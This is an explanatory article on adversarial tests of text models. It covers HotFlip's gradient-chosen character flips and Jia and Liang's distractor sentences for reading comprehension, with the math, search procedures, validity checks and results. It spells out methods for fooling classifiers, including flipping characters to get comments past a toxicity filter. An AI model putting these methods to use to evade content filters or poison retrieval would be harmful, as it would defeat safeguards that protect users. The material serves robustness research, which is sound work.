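# Character edits and distractor sentences as tests of text models: HotFlip and adversarial reading comprehension

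## Testing a text model by changing its input

One way to test a text model is to take an input it handles correctly, change it in a way that keeps the right answer the same for a human reader, and see whether the model now makes a mistake. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Two methods from 2017 became templates for such tests on text. One uses the model's gradients to choose a few characters to change. The other adds a misleading sentence to a passage that the model must answer a question about.

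In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to sort news items into four classes. One item reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The network classified it as World with 57% probability. When they changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, making it "mooP", the network classified the item as Science/Technology with 95% probability.

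The second case comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). A passage about the Super Bowl mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a strong question-answering system of the time, answered correctly. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF's answer changed to Jeff Dean, even though the added sentence is about a different player in a different game and gives his jersey number, not his age.

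### Loss, gradient and access

The loss grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Before the edit, the Soweto item had a loss of −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. After the edit, the correct class, World, had a probability of at most 5%, so the loss was at least 3.0. A tester who wants the model to err looks for the change that raises the loss most.

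The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose a little. Training uses the same calculation for the model's parameters instead of its input. Computing the model's output takes one forward pass, and computing the gradient takes one additional backward pass. A query is one run of the tested model on one candidate input.

Tests differ in how much access to the model they need. HotFlip is a white-box test because it needs the model's parameters and gradients. Black-box tests use the model's outputs at most, and Jia and Liang built them for three levels of access. AddAny, which assembles a distractor word by word, needs the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. AddSent needs only the final answers for a handful of candidate sentences. AddOneSent needs nothing from the model, since it adds a random sentence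 that people have approved. A tester who sees only final answers can miss progress, because a change that cuts the correct answer's probability from 90% to 60% looks the same as one that has no effect.

A tester without access to a model's internals can train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and hope that they transfer to the original, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in their survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*. Results are usually reported as an attack success rate, which *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines as the percentage of attempts that find a successful adversarial example. A rate obtained with gradients does not measure how often someone with only a public interface would succeed.

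### How models read text

A neural network takes numbers as input, so a text model must first convert letters into numbers, and the method of conversion determines what an edit does. A character-level model converts each character separately. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) used an alphabet of 70 characters and turned each input character into a one-hot vector of 70 numbers, with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Their network read up to 1,014 characters. Most versions distinguished upper from lower case only when the experiment called for it, and a model that merges the two cannot tell "mooP" from "moop".

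A word-level model looks each word up in a fixed vocabulary and gives every string outside it the same placeholder. Changing "mood" to "mooP" would therefore remove the word "mood" without putting anything misleading in its place. The classifier in HotFlip instead builds a vector for any string from its characters. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "talk" to "taln", the words with the nearest vectors were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". They suggest that character-level models are more likely to misbehave under small edits because the vectors are crowded together, so a typo can move a word's vector close to that of a different word.

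Most current language models take subword tokens as input, which are word pieces from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, but a misspelling of it is split into several that rarely appeared together in the training data. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) point out in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* that subword models can therefore represent any string but still depend on the order of characters within and across the pieces.

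### Why the methods for images do not carry over

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced it for images with changes too small to see that nevertheless flip a network's prediction. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast recipe. It shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

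η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss, x the image and η the change. In one demonstration ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The method works because the small changes to each input add up in the output. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the output moves by εmn. With 150,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.01, a step of 0.007 moves the output by 10.5, though no single pixel has visibly changed.

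Text, unlike an image, can't be changed in such small steps. Moving 0.007 of the way from the one-hot vector of "d" to that of "P" gives a vector that stands for no character, so an edit has to replace the whole character. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, add two more differences. People notice a changed letter and spelling checkers flag it, and a small change can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "not" is deleted.

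The tester has to search a finite but very large set of possible edits. A flip replaces one character with another. A 200-character news item over a 70-character alphabet allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 different flips and about 95 million pairs of flips. Trying every combination is infeasible beyond one or two flips, so HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate which flips are worth trying.

### The two test beds

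HotFlip used a version of the AG's News dataset that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built from a corpus of 496,835 news articles. They kept only the titles and descriptions of articles in the four largest classes (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology). The dataset has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items. The task is not hard. Their best method on it, which counted short word sequences, misclassified 7.64% of test items, while their character-level networks misclassified between 9.5% and 15.7%.

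Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions on passages from 536 Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a span of text copied from the passage. The main measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for word overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and a system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores articles, so two of the four returned words are right (precision 0.5) and both reference words are present (recall 1). F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 67 on a 100-point scale. Answering "Jeff Dean" instead of "John Elway" scores 0 because the names share no words. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

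When Jia and Liang wrote their paper, the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. Systems passed the human score in September 2018 and reached 95.38 in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The 2017 scores are out of date, but the testing method does not depend on them.

### What makes a test valid

Jia and Liang set out the logic in a form that also fits other tasks. Let D be a test set of triples (p, q, a), each a passage, a question and the correct answer, and let v be the F1 score of model f on one triple. Ordinary accuracy is the average:

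Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f)

An adversary A is a function that turns each triple into a new one. Adversarial accuracy is the average over the new triples:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

The second score is meaningful only if a human judges the new answer correct for the new passage and question. The new passage, question and answer must also be close to the originals. Otherwise the adversary could swap in an unrelated item that the model gets wrong, and the score would fall for reasons other than a change to the input.

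A distance between texts can't reliably stand in for both conditions. The natural choice is edit distance, the least number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "mooP" is one edit away from the original and the Jeff Dean sentence is more than sixty, yet neither changes the correct answer. Deleting "not" takes three or four edits and may reverse it. Choosing a different distance doesn't remove the problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that building a distance which always puts inputs with the same correct label nearer than inputs with a different one is as hard as solving the task perfectly.

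Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out any flip that makes another word in the vocabulary, so "mood" could not become "moot". They then had crowdworkers label 600 news items, half of them altered, with at least three workers per item. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. Comparing human accuracy on clean and altered text is the standard check, and *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also uses it as its test of validity. The drop of 1.78 points suggests that the edits generally left the correct label unchanged, but it does not show that every edit did. Even on the clean items, people disagreed with the official label about one time in eight.

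The question given to judges also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns against asking whether two sentences are "similar", because people may say yes when the sentences differ by only a few words but mean different things. It proposes asking judges to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the meaning is preserved. That question suits tests that swap synonyms but is too strict for distractors. Adding the sentence about Jeff Dean changes what the passage says, but the example is still valid because the answer to the question has not changed. Jia and Liang call such a sentence compatible, meaning that it does not contradict the correct answer.

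### Oversensitivity and overstability

The two opening cases show different weaknesses. The "mooP" classifier is oversensitive, meaning that its answer changes when the meaning of the text does not. An overstable model treats texts alike even when their meanings differ. Jia and Liang illustrate this with a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and another about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. An overstable system accepts either sentence as an answer to a question about Tesla because most of the words match.

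The Super Bowl case shows overstability, though it resembles oversensitivity because the model's answer changed while the correct answer did not. When comparing single sentences with the question, the system did not distinguish "Champ Bowl XXXIV" from "Super Bowl XXXIII". A more direct test of overstability changes the input's meaning and checks that the output changes accordingly. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tested dialogue systems with edits that preserve meaning ("Should-Not-Change") and edits that change it ("Should-Change").

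A model can do much worse on tests of overstability than on tests of oversensitivity. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured the two separately in Chinese, using natural questions and passages from a search engine. RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, had an F1 score of 84.16 on ordinary test questions, 75.16 on the oversensitivity set (reworded questions) and 47.03 on the overstability set (passages with a tempting wrong span). The gap between the last two scores is partly due to selection, because every question in the overstability set was chosen after RoBERTa or a second model had failed on it, while only half of the questions in the oversensitivity set were chosen that way.

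More recent models show the split too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) scored four models from 2024 and 2025 for staying correct under change. GPT-4o-mini fell to 0.68 when interfering context surrounded the question, and Phi-4-mini to 0.47 when the quality of the input was poor. The stronger o4-mini stayed at 0.96 or above on changes that preserve meaning. (Some recent work uses "oversensitivity" for something else, the refusal of harmless requests, as Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, do.)

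Making a model less sensitive to small input changes can also make it miss changes that alter the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested an image classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would alter its correct answer. Within that limit, they altered digits until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. Similarly, a text model that has learned to ignore every one-letter change will also ignore the change from "now" to "not".

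### Forerunners

People were evading text classifiers well before neural networks became the dominant method. Jia and Liang cite earlier work on spam filters. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues analysed filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed how an adversary can recover the weights of a linear filter and then write messages to get past it.

The study most similar to HotFlip is by Belinkov and Bisk, who added typing errors to text for machine translation without using gradients or feedback from the model. One kind of noise swapped two neighbouring letters inside each word of four or more letters, another replaced one letter in every word with an adjacent letter on the keyboard, and a third used misspellings by real writers. The table gives their German-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

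| System | Unit it reads | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| char2char | characters | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | subword tokens | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| charCNN | words built from characters | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |

All three systems did far worse on noisy text. Reading subword tokens did not protect Nematus, which scored lowest in every noisy condition. But the synthetic noise changed nearly every word, far more than a hurried typist would. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to limit the distortion, so they looked for the few edits that would do the most damage.

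## Choosing character edits from the gradient: HotFlip

HotFlip uses one forward pass and one backward pass to estimate how much each possible character flip in a text would raise the loss. The tester makes the flip with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient on the edited text, and repeats until the model makes an error or the tester reaches the limit on edits.

### The estimate for a single flip

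The network receives each character as a one-hot vector, which Ebrahimi and colleagues write as x_ij for the j-th character in the i-th word. A padding symbol fills out shorter words so that every word has n characters. J(x, y) is the loss on text x when the correct label is y.

A flip from character a to character b changes one of these vectors by turning the 1 in a's place into 0 and the 0 in b's place into 1. This is the same as adding a vector v to the encoded text, where v has −1 in a's place, +1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else, including every other position in the text.

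For a small step v, the loss changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by the step:

J(x + v, y) − J(x, y) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v

All but two entries of v are zero, so only two terms of the product remain:

estimate(a → b) = ∂J/∂x_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij^(a)

HotFlip estimates how much replacing a character would change the loss by taking the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one. It picks the word i, the position j and the new character b that make this difference largest.

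The loss has a derivative for b even though b is not in the text. A program normally converts a character to a vector by looking up a row in a table. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that multiplying the character's one-hot vector by the whole table gives the same row, and that the multiplication, unlike the lookup, has a derivative for every entry in the one-hot vector, including b's. In HotFlip's classifier, each row held 25 numbers. If h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the 25 numbers at some position, and w_a and w_b are the rows for a and b, the estimated change in loss from replacing a with b is h · (w_b − w_a). The backward pass gives h for all positions, so each estimate then takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

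The term for a, the original character, is the same for every flip at one position. Dropping it leaves the ranking of replacements at that position unchanged but makes comparisons between positions wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a news classifier reads the word "bank". To keep the table small, this example uses an alphabet of six letters and gives each word five places, so the fifth place in "bank" holds padding. The derivatives below are invented.

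| Character | Place 1 (now b) | Place 2 (now a) | Place 3 (now n) | Place 4 (now k) | Place 5 (now padding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| b | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| k | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| n | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| t | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| x | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| padding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Each of the four letters has five possible replacements, so there are 20 possible flips. The largest derivative in the table is 1.0, for x in place 2. But the letter already there, a, has a derivative of 0.8, so the estimate for changing "bank" to "bxnk" is only 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

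The flip b → t in place 1 has the highest estimate, 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1, but HotFlip rejects it because it produces "tank", a known word. The next highest is n → x in place 3, at 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. The tester therefore changes "bank" to "baxk" and runs the classifier on it to measure the actual loss.

### Insertions, deletions and swaps

An insertion pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so in one-hot terms it changes several characters. Turning "bank" into "baxnk" takes three flips: place 3 goes from n to x, place 4 from k to n, and place 5 from padding to k. A deletion pulls the later letters to the left in the same manner. Ebrahimi and colleagues add up the estimates for all the flips in the chain and divide by the length of the combined vector:

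score = (1/√(2N)) · Σ (derivative for the new character − derivative for the old character)

The sum runs over the N positions that change. Each flip adds (−1)² + (+1)² = 2 to the vector's squared length, so the vector's length is √(2N). If the sum were not divided by this length, an edit could outrank others merely because it takes more flips.

With the invented derivatives, the insertion of x before n gives

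(0.7 + 0.2) + (0.2 + 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.0) = 1.4

and 1.4/√6 is 0.57. The flip n → x has a raw estimate of 0.9, and 0.9/√2 is 0.64. The insertion leads before the division and the flip leads after it. Deleting the n to make "bak" involves two flips, n → k in place 3 and k → padding in place 4. They add up to 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and 0.7/√4 is 0.35.

In an implementation, N should count only the places where the character changes. If a tester inserts a third "o" into "mood", the first three letters stay where they are, and only the last two places change. The word also needs at least one place of padding at the end, as Ebrahimi and colleagues assume, or the insertion would push its last letter out of the grid.

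Dividing the input into words keeps these chains short. In a network that takes the text as a single sequence of characters, such as the 1,014-character network of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, an insertion near the start would shift every later character and require a chain of up to a thousand flips. The sum also treats each shifted letter as a separate change. But a convolutional network detects the same letter patterns wherever they occur, so its output may hardly change when "nk" moves by one place. Estimates for insertions and deletions are therefore less reliable than estimates for flips.

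Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) extend the method to machine translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. They add a fourth edit, swapping two neighbouring letters, which amounts to two flips. They also tried dividing by both the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values, here 2N) and the L2 norm (the ordinary length, √(2N)), and found that normalising made little difference. In the news experiments, about 80% of the chosen edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions among the rest.

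### Combining several edits

Changing the model's prediction often takes more than one edit, and each edit changes the gradient. In the example, the derivatives for "bank" no longer apply once the word is "baxk". Methods for making several edits differ mainly in how often they recompute the gradient.

The fastest method computes the gradient once and makes all the edits together. Ebrahimi and colleagues do this during training, when speed matters most, by applying the r flips with the highest estimates. The translation paper has a "one-shot" variant that picks the best edit for each word separately, which avoids sorting the estimates across the whole text. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on tokens, which selects the five positions with the largest gradients and replaces the token at each with the vocabulary item whose vector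 has the largest dot product with the gradient there. That rule can waste edits, because a position may have a large gradient while no available replacement lies in its direction. All these variants ignore interactions between edits, so two edits that each look harmful may do little together.

Greedy search makes the best edit, recomputes the gradient and picks again. It can't go back on an early choice that turns out badly. Beam search keeps the best b edited texts at each stage, and proceeds as follows:

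1. Begin with the original text as the only candidate.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on each candidate. The forward pass gives its true loss and shows whether the model now errs.
3. Estimate the effect of every permitted edit to every candidate.
4. Score the resulting texts and keep the best b.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a candidate succeeds or the budget is spent.

Much depends on the score in step 4. The original HotFlip adds up the estimates along the path. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are three successive edits, x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two edits, then

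score = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where each term is the estimate for one edit. Any error in the first estimate stays in the score to the end. In the translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the earlier terms with the true loss of the text so far:

score = J(x₂) + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

The search has to run the forward pass on x₂ anyway, so getting the true loss requires no extra computation. HotFlip reports that ranking by the true loss performed better.

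The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example. A text has a loss of 0.5 and two possible first edits. Edit A is estimated to raise the loss by 0.9 but raises it by only 0.2, to 0.7. Edit B is estimated to raise it by 0.6 but raises it by 1.3, to 1.8. The best second edit has an estimate of 0.5 after A and 0.4 after B. The sum of estimates puts A first, by 1.4 to 1.0. If the score instead adds the true loss after the first edit to the estimate for the second, B leads by 2.2 to 1.2. B is clearly the better path, since its first edit already brings the model close to failure or past it.

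The beam width needed depends on the texts. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran HotFlip on a toxic-comment classifier and counted the flips needed before it stopped labeling a comment as toxic. Their HotFlip+, in the last row, uses a beam of 3 but runs the classifier on many more candidates.

| Search | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, the 85% without repeated profanities |
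|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 (greedy) | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| Beam width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| Beam width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |

For most comments, greedy search did about as well as a beam of 10. The difference comes almost entirely from comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities. Judging from the two columns, those comments took an average of roughly 80 flips with greedy search and 18 with a beam of 5. Widening the beam from 5 to 10 gained almost nothing.

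A poorly tuned search can make a model look more robust than it is. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, adapted HotFlip to replace tokens in film reviews of up to 100 words, with a limit of 15% of the tokens. With the settings from the original paper, the search failed to change RoBERTa's prediction on 37.0% of the reviews. After they tuned the settings and the search procedure, it failed on 7.1%. The model was the same in both runs. (They allowed edits that change the meaning, so the figures measure the strength of the search, and not how often the model errs on valid adversarial examples.)

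### What the tester has to decide

The budget limits how far the text may drift from the original. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed edits to at most 10% of the characters in a news item and used beam search with a beam size of 10. For translation, they raised the limit to 20%. They used greedy search to remove a chosen word from the translation, and a beam size of 5 for the harder task of replacing it with a particular word. For both tasks, they changed the loss to depend only on the chosen word and left the rest of the procedure as it was.

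Ebrahimi and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the classifier gives a wrong class at least a set probability, called the required confidence. If the wrong class only had to be the most probable of the four, an edit could succeed with a probability little higher than 25%. In one of their examples, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" moves an item about the British politician Gordon Brown from 75% World to 94% Business. That edit succeeds at a required confidence of 0.9 but fails at 0.95. Greedy search falls behind beam search most clearly when the required confidence is high, so a comparison between two tests is fair only if both use the same required confidence.

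The rule against edits that produce known words, which excluded "tank", helps keep the correct answer unchanged. In the translation paper's German example, changing "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) should change the translation, so a system that then writes "nude" has made no mistake. The rule doesn't catch rare words or surnames missing from the model's vocabulary, or misspellings that people read as a different word. It also doesn't catch a harmless-looking garble that hides the one word on which the answer depends. Human judges still need to check the edits.

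Replacing whole words raises the opposite problem, because every replacement is a known word. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the same difference of derivatives to a word-level sentiment classifier, but had to add stricter conditions. The two words had to be the same part of speech, and their vectors needed a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means they point the same way). The search could not replace function words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another. Under these conditions they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the sentences the classifier had got right.

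### How accurate the estimate is

In the translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how well the estimates predicted the actual increase in loss. In each German test sentence, they made the flip with the highest estimate in every word, then compared the resulting increase in loss with the sum of the estimates for those flips. The Spearman correlation was 0.61. This measure compares only the order of the values, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The estimates also varied much less than the actual increases.

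A correlation of 0.61 is moderate, and the way it was measured makes it hard to apply to single flips. Both totals tend to grow with the number of words in a sentence, which may raise the correlation. But the comparison includes only the flips with the highest estimate in each word, and excluding the rest may lower it.

Gradient estimates of how much an edit raises the loss can be too small because the loss curve gets steeper as the model loses confidence. For example, when a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 99%, that class leads by a margin s of 4.6, and the loss, ln(1 + e^−s), is 0.01. The slope there is only −0.01, so for two edits that would lower s by 3 and by 6, the gradient gives estimated increases of 0.03 and 0.06. The true increases are 0.17 and 1.61. Both estimates are far too small, especially the second, but they rank the edits correctly.

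The edits keep their order in this example because each edit's effect on s was known exactly. In a real network, the margin also changes nonlinearly with the input, and the gradient gives only its slope at the starting point, so a bad edit can outrank a good one. The same curve explains why adding estimates along a path works poorly in beam search. Estimates are smaller for a text on which the model is confident than for one on which it is unsure, so they are not on the same scale.

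Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, give examples of the gap between estimated and actual changes in loss for single-word replacements in a sentiment classifier. They were looking for edits that lower the loss, but they used the same kind of approximation. In one case the loss fell by 0.3675, from 0.4457 to 0.0782, against an estimated drop of 0.0012. In another it fell by 0.4191, against an estimate of 0.0379. Both estimates had the right direction but were too small, by factors of about 300 and 11. Part of the gap may arise because their formula leaves out the term for the word being replaced.

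The error also has a general bound. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) uses the same difference of derivatives to draw samples from probability models over discrete data. If L is the greatest rate at which the gradient can change, the error is at most L/2 times the squared length of the step. One flip has a squared length of 2, so its error can be as large as L. N flips have a squared length of 2N and a possible error of NL, which is another reason to distrust long insertions. The tester can reduce the error by preferring replacements whose vectors lie close to the current one. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models mishandle, restricts its search in this way. This restriction excludes distant replacements that may do more damage.

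In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) tested how often the gradient's top estimate is right when replacing tokens. They altered passages so that a search system would return them for unrelated questions. The gradient identified the best replacement token 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. Choosing from tens of thousands of tokens is harder than choosing from 70 characters, so these figures don't transfer directly to character flips.

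Cardoso and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 with the best gradient ranks. Replacements that helped were spread almost evenly over those ranks, but the largest gains were mostly near the top. The gradient also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting marks. A high rank is weak evidence that a particular edit will work, but a shortlist of high-ranking edits is still a good place to look for a very strong one.

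Because the gradient only estimates an edit's effect, later methods use it to shortlist edits and then run the model on the shortlist. Gil and colleagues built HotFlip+ because the estimate is "not guaranteed to be correct". It discards edits with low estimates, computes the true toxicity score of the text each remaining edit produces, and keeps the texts with the lowest scores. In their table, this reduced the average number of flips from 4.5 to 3.2, even with a narrower beam.

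Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, do the same on a larger scale to build harder translation tests. They keep a beam of 50 texts, shortlist 200 replacements by gradient, and draw 64 candidates for each text. They score all the candidates, about 3,200 per step, with the actual objective, and add 15 random candidates to the beam to keep the texts varied. The search may change the meaning freely. For example, it turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The results are therefore new test sentences that need new reference translations, not adversarial examples of the original ones.

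Running the model on a shortlist of edits doesn't help if the gradient ranked the good edits too low to be included. Real text gives a network only one-hot vectors, but the gradient also depends on how the function behaves between them. Grathwohl and colleagues note that many continuous functions can agree on all the discrete inputs but may have different gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows that someone can exploit this deliberately. In the original sentiment model, HotFlip changed the prediction on 31.7% of the examples by editing a single token. After a manipulation that drew the gradient towards the first token, HotFlip usually edited that token first, without success, and 31.4% of the examples needed two edits. In another version, the gradient pointed to function words, and HotFlip tried all of those before it reached the words that mattered.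 When HotFlip needs many flips to change a prediction, the cause may be an uninformative gradient rather than a robust model.

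## Results on character-level classifiers and translators

On a news classifier, edits chosen with HotFlip caused errors on almost every item, while the same number of random edits had almost no effect. On translation systems of the same period, random edits did nearly as much damage as chosen ones. Using the gradient to choose edits clearly helped only when the tester targeted one particular word of the translation.

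### Attacks on the news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, which builds each word's vector with filters that respond to short runs of letters and then processes the vectors in order. On unaltered text, it misclassified 8.27% of the AG's News test items, fewer than the character-level networks of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun did.

They built adversarial examples for a tenth of the test set, or 760 items. Beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the items even at a required confidence of 0.9. At a confidence of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character item, where the limit was 10%. Ebrahimi's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, reports 5.28% at a confidence of 0.9. Only 30% of the examples had one or two edits, so the "mooP" example has fewer edits than most. A more typical example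 is an item about Microsoft that contains "Ciruses", "rAll" and "stretgthen seturity".

The same number of random edits changed the prediction on only 2.7% of items at a confidence of 0.5. When Ebrahimi ran the beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient, the rate rose to 6.2%. The search procedure therefore contributes little without the gradient, which accounts for nearly all of HotFlip's success.

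Random edits eventually work if the tester allows enough of them. On the toxic-comment classifier of Gil and colleagues, it took 56.0 random flips on average to change a prediction, about four times as many as with greedy HotFlip. They also tried picking the character to which the classifier's attention layer gave the most weight and replacing it with a random one. This took 70.6 flips, more than choosing the position at random.

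The type of edit mattered too. For news items of up to 25 words, Ebrahimi compared attacks that could use only one type:

| Edit allowed | Average number of edits | Correct predictions made wrong | Wrong predictions made correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 3.64 | 99.39% | 15.62% |
| Insertion | 3.95 | 82.92% | 40.10% |
| Deletion | 4.69 | 79.26% | 32.81% |

The last column covers items that the classifier got wrong before the attack. An edit that changes the prediction on one of these items may correct it, so a tester should compute the attack success rate only over items that the classifier first got right.

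The edits were also specific to the model. Ebrahimi tested flipped texts that had fooled the CharCNN-LSTM on the character-level network of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, which does not divide text into words. Its error rate was 12.20% on these texts, compared with 9.63% after the same number of random flips and 9.07% on the original text. A success rate above 90% on one classifier is therefore a poor guide to how the same altered texts would affect another.

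An attack that finds no errors doesn't prove that none exist. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates an upper limit on how much one edit can change the margin by which the correct class leads. If the margin is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can change the prediction. For a convolutional classifier trained to keep that limit low, the method guarantees a correct prediction under any single edit for 38.80% of AG's News items, and under any two edits for 13.93%. The remaining items may still be safe, because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer. The guarantee also covers edits that HotFlip rules out, such as those that produce another known word.

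### Did people still read the items correctly?

Annotators were only slightly less accurate on the altered news items than on the clean ones. Ebrahimi examined their errors and found four altered items for which all the annotators agreed on a label other than the official one.

Three of the four were ambiguous to begin with. One of these was about a trade dispute between the EU and the US. The annotators labeled it World, but its label in the dataset was Business. The fourth was about odd things for sale on eBay, including a "PC museum", which the attack had changed to "P\museul". Without that clue, the annotators chose Business instead of Science/Technology. Ebrahimi thinks at least one annotator would probably have chosen correctly without the edit. That item is not a valid adversarial example, since the edit misled people as well as the classifier.

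Gil and colleagues found a similarly small drop for toxic comments. Their annotators judged 89.8% of the original comments toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. They altered the comments with a second network, which they had trained to imitate HotFlip.

### Why a few characters are enough

As "taln" showed, one edit can move a word's vector close to those of other words. Ebrahimi and colleagues give more examples:

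| Original word | Altered word | Nearest known words |
|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| you | yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

A person who reads "loral" in a sentence about local elections infers "local" from the context, but the network passes its later layers a vector close to that of "moral". Ebrahimi notes that deletions tend to do less harm because the shortened word often keeps its prefix or tense. For example, the vector for "actr" is still close to those of words about acting. This is consistent with the lower success rate of deletions in the attacks.

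The table illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how common it is, because its words were chosen so that the original was not among the five nearest. Crowded vectors also can't be the whole explanation. If any typo could turn one word into another, random edits would have fooled the classifier far more than 2.7% of the time. Ebrahimi found that HotFlip's edits moved a word's vector much further than random edits did.

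Character-level models are not always more fragile than others. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that a character-level model stayed robust to random character noise, even when they trained it with the same objective as subword models. Changing one character alters only one of the model's input units and can't break up a token. Because the noise was random, this result does not contradict the success of edits chosen to fool a particular character-level model.

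### The word-level version

Whole-word replacements were much harder to find. Ebrahimi and colleagues succeeded on only 2% of film-review sentences when they replaced at most two words and applied their conditions for preserving meaning.

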